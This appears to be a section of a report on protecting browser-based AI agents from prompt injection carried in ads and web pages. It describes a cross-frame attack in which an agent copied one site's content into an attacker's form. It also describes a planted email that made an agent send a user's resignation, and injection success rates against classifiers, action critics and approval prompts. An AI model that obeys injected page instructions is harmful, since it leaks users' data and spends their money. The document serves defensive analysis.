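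A few weeks after Parker's post, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents. Some of the agents read a page and the frames inside it together, which put text from different sites in one context. Instructions from one site could then make the agent reveal what it had read on another, and the only protection was the model's resistance to injection.

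Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out such an attack on Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Their malicious page contained a frame from another site. When the user asked for a summary, the agent copied the frame's contents into a form, which the page then automatically submitted to the attacker. Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Chrome with Gemini also met the conditions for the attack, provided an injection succeeded.

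The researchers point out that a malicious ad could do the reverse and steal content from the page around it. This might be easier in one respect, because a site that sells ad space already allows the ad's frame on its page, while many sensitive sites refuse to load inside another site's page.

Google, Microsoft and Brave sent replies that the researchers call thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end injection attack. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) makes much the same case as the two researchers and mainly recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. Berschadski reports in *Future Mode Part 2* (2026) that by August 2026 Chrome was limiting its agent to sites strictly relevant to the task, but does not mention whether Chrome now hides unrelated frames.

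Other products set coarser limits. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude is blocked from whole categories of sites, such as those with pirated content, and asks for permission before opening a financial site. Atlas has a logged-out mode in which the agent works without the user's account credentials (Fortune, 2025). An attacker who used an ad to deceive a logged-out agent would have less to steal.

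ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode goes much further by limiting browsing to stored copies of pages, to stop attackers from using live requests to carry data out. This should also prevent a new ad auction, but the agent could not book the room either. A stored page can still contain hidden instructions.

### Separating the user's request from the page

Chrome also uses spotlighting, which instructs the model to give much more weight to the user's and developer's instructions than to anything on a page. Like the label on an ad, this works only if the reader, in this case the model, takes it into account. Most of the warnings in AdInject's prompts had little effect. Developers now also train their models to resist injections.

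OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company finds attacks to train on.

1. A model that plays the attacker writes an injection.
2. A simulator works out how the agent would respond and returns the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses this to improve the injection, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version.
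4. OpenAI trains the agent to resist the attacks that succeed.

In one attack it found, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that resistance to indirect injections had risen from 96.23% to 99.79% in internal tests. The share of successful attacks therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or by a factor of about 18. But the tests used attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI had also used to train the model, so a criminal with a different approach might succeed more often. OpenAI's post about Atlas compares prompt injection to online scams and says it is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

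### Classifiers that look for injected instructions

A classifier is a separate program that checks what the agent reads and flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. Chrome's classifier runs while the main model plans and can block the resulting action. Anthropic's looks for hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons, among other things.

The closest equivalent in advertising to the agent's classifier is the scanner that checks an ad before it runs. The classifier's large advantage is that it examines the same page the agent received, so cloaking cannot hide an attack from it.

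Early results were poor. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that new protections for its Chrome extension had cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2% when the agent worked without supervision. Willison (2025), a software developer who often writes about prompt injection, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". By default, the extension asked users to approve risky actions, and Anthropic did not recommend the unsupervised mode.

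Later tests went better, as the table shows. The first row comes from Anthropic's November 2025 post, and the others come from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without added protections | With them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web browsing, Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Web browsing, Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen, Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
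| Coding, Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding with a stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The protections in the Fable 5.1 browsing test also included a check on the agent's actions, so the 0% cannot be attributed to the classifier alone. The test covered 110 scenarios with ten attempts at each. Even if real attacks were just like these, up to about 2.7% of scenarios could be vulnerable and the test could still have recorded no successful attacks.

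Real attacks could also be stronger than the browsing attacks in the test, which Anthropic's testers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then reused. In the last coding test, by contrast, the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on and had 200 attempts at each. It succeeded at least once in 36 of them, even with the classifier on.

Anthropic considers that test far easier for the attacker than real life, where criminals do not know the exact set-up and risk detection with each attempt. That is a fair point about attacks on one company's coding agent, but an advertiser is in a better position because it can buy thousands of views, run several versions of an ad and keep the one that gets the most clicks. It still would not see the agent's reasoning, and the ad platform might notice the attack.

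One protection sometimes weakened another. When a filter suspects that a request to Fable 5.1 involves hacking or dangerous biology, an older model answers instead. Of the 29 browsing attacks that succeeded without added protections, 21 succeeded after the older model had taken over.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues more broadly against relying on classifiers, because well-developed attacks now resemble ordinary persuasion. Detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the facts needed to check it. In the post's example, a 2025 email that looked like a routine message about a company restructuring worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests. The claim "only two rooms left" in an ad poses the same problem, because the wording doesn't show whether it is true.

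OpenAI accepts that some attacks will succeed and tries to limit what they can achieve. If ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, a check called Safe Url either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer. OpenAI says that checking links this way does not make a page's content trustworthy. For example, the check would not stop an agent from booking a hotel that doesn't exist.

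### A second model that checks each action

Chrome also has a model called the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action the main model proposes. Suppose the user wants a room for under €150, and an ad leads the agent to propose buying a travel club membership. The critic vetoes the purchase because it doesn't match the user's request. The main model then has to find another way to continue, and it can hand the task back to the user if the critic keeps vetoing its proposals.

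The critic receives a description of the action but not the page's raw text, so the ad cannot give it instructions directly. Meta's researchers divided their experimental ad reviewer in a similar way, and the model that gave the verdict never read the landing page.

This separation also limits what the critic can detect. If the agent proposes to pay €139 for a room at the fake Lisbon hotel, the action matches the request. The signs of fraud are on the page, which the critic does not read. By contrast, the automatic check in Anthropic's Claude in Chrome can see the latest screenshot, so it may detect a suspicious page, but the page may also influence it.

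Developers combine these protections, hoping one will catch what another misses. If a classifier and an action check each missed 10% of attacks, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% of attacks would get past both. But their mistakes could be related. The fake hotel could get past both because its page contains no injected instructions and the booking is what the user wanted.

Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives a success rate for Chrome's critic. Published figures for other agents can look better than the results outsiders get. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports that a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time, and that Anthropic said the agent was working as designed.

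### Asking the user before paying

Chrome's agent asks the user before it opens a banking or medical site, which it recognises from a fixed list. It also asks before signing in with a saved password, and the model never has direct access to the password. Before a purchase, the agent tries to stop and ask for permission or let the user complete the last step. Berschadski makes a stronger claim, that Chrome requires explicit approval before a financial transaction.

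Some of these checks rely on a model to recognise that an action is important. A payment page with an ordinary "Pay" button should be easy to recognise. A free trial that turns into a paid subscription is less obvious, and a dishonest site has an incentive to disguise it.

Many advertising controls depended on a person being present, and requiring a person to approve an agent's actions restores that condition. This requirement is most like the rule that lets an ad redirect the page only after a click, since both treat a person's action as permission. An agent can be tricked into clicking, but it should not be able to approve its own request.

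How well approval protects users depends on how carefully they check the request. Suppose an agent has filled a basket in the fake ALDI shop and asks its user to approve a payment of A$124 to ALDI for a television. The user asked for a cheap television and recognises the name, so the request looks fine. The request would be more useful if it also showed the web domain that would receive the money and that the agent had arrived through an ad. OpenAI advises Atlas users to take a moment to verify the action and the information it would share.

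A user who has approved 20 harmless requests from an agent probably won't study the next one. Claude's side panel now defaults to "Automatically approve", in which Claude screens its own actions and stops only when something seems to need the user's attention. Users can still choose to approve every action. With the default, they see fewer requests and may read them more carefully, but they depend on the screening to identify the actions they should review.

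Another approach is to predict what the user would allow. In a May 2026 paper listed by the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, researchers studied how people make these decisions and trained a model to predict them. They argue that conventional permission systems do not suit agents. Predicting decisions could spare users many interruptions, but a model that learned from careless approvals might repeat them.

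Atlas also has a Watch Mode, meant to keep the user aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites. A user who watches might notice a strange pop-up, but watching takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Wang and colleagues designed AdInject for agents that nobody watches, and argue that the visibility of the malicious text to people matters less in that case.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic give no figures in these documents for how often users refuse a fraudulent payment, so user approval is the hardest of these protections to judge, even though it may be the last one before payment. Anthropic also tells users that they remain responsible for purchases Claude makes for them, so a user who approves a scam may have to bear the loss.

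### How an ad blocker would work for an agent

Ad blockers, unlike the protections described so far, are meant to keep ads from loading. Nearly a billion people use one, according to NYU Tandon's *Ad blockers may be showing users more problematic ads, study finds*. Ad blockers usually work from a filter list, a long file of rules that volunteers or companies keep up to date. There are two main kinds of rule.

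- Some rules name web addresses. When a page requests something from one of them, the blocker cancels the request.
- Others describe parts of a page, such as a box with a "sponsored" tag, and hide them after they arrive.

If an ad blocker cancels the request for an ad, the ad's code never runs and its words never reach the page, which protects both the browser and the model. If the blocker only hides the ad's box, the text stays in the page code, where an agent that reads the code may find it.

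Filter lists have an advantage over lists of malicious sites, which criminals could evade by changing domains every few hours. An ad blocker uses its filter list to block the companies that deliver ads, and those companies tend to keep their domains for years. It therefore does not need to identify which ads are malicious. The attackers behind adsloader.com obtained ad space through DoubleClick, so a blocker that cancelled a page's request to DoubleClick would have stopped the ad before the browser contacted the attackers' servers.

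Ad-blocking lists miss ads that a publisher delivers from its own servers, unless somebody has written a rule for that site. A rule that hides sponsored listings can stop working when a shop changes its page design. Ad blocking also doesn't stop malicious links in Reddit posts or unpaid search results, or text that a site's owner has planted for agents.

### When a blocker lets some ads through

Some blockers deliberately allow certain ads. Adblock Plus's Acceptable Ads programme, which has more than 300 million users, keeps lists of approved exchanges and publishers and lets their ads through if they are not too intrusive. NYU Tandon researchers led by Ritik Roongta, who also worked on AdLens, compared the ads people saw with this setting and with no blocker, examining more than 1,200 ads in the United States and Germany.

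People who used Acceptable Ads saw 13.6% more problematic ads. This category covered deceptive health claims, fake countdown timers and fraud, as well as alcohol ads shown to minors and political ads without proper disclosure. The increase came from exchanges that were already on the approved list, while those that had recently joined the programme showed fewer problematic ads than before. The researchers wonder whether the exchanges already on the list recognise people with blockers and treat them differently.

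The finding is a reason for caution about exceptions to ad blocking, but it does not show that full blocking is harmful. The 13.6% figure is also less precise than it looks, because an AI model classified the ads and agreed with human experts only 79% of the time. It is unclear from NYU Tandon's summary whether the number of problematic ads increased or their share of all ads did. A blocker that removed most ads could raise the share while lowering the number.

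Still, the programme's standards are mainly about whether an ad annoys people. A small text ad that is unlikely to bother anyone can contain a false claim or an instruction for an agent. A developer who wanted an agent to allow some ads would need different standards, such as whether anyone had verified the advertiser and checked the text for hidden instructions.

No published experiment seems to have compared the same agents on live websites with and without an ad blocker. AdInject suggests that blocking ads might have little effect on task completion, since GPT-4o completed about as many tasks without the paper's injected ad as with it. But those test sites did not need ads to work. NYU Tandon reports that nearly a third of websites run scripts that detect and respond to ad blockers, and some of those sites might block the agent.

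### What blocking would cost

An agent that never sees ads could miss a good offer. If the Lisbon hotel advertises a 20% discount that appears nowhere else, the user will pay more. For most purchases, the loss is probably small, because the agent can search for hotels, compare prices and check each hotel's own site for discounts. Ads are most useful for telling people about things they would not have looked for, and an agent with a specific task needs that less. A user who wants special offers could ask the agent to include ads but not to buy from them without approval.

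The cost to publishers is more serious. NYU Tandon estimates their losses from ad blocking at $54 billion a year. Agents that block ads would not always add to this, because advertisers often don't pay for views from data centres. When an agent runs in its user's own browser, blocking ads would usually cost the publisher money, although the advertiser would otherwise have paid for an ad that no person saw.

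Publishers may lose more from people who let an agent read an article for them and never open the page. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) suggests that publishers could attach an ad to the content they give an agent, and that the agent's maker could show it with the answer. The paper acknowledges that makers have little reason to do this, particularly when they sell their own ads, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT. It proposes either a rule requiring them to carry the ads, like the must-carry rules for broadcast television, or an agreement to share revenue with publishers.

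If the software passed the ad straight to the user without letting the model read it, instructions in the ad could not affect the agent. The user could still click on the ad and reach a scam, so somebody would have to check the advertiser.
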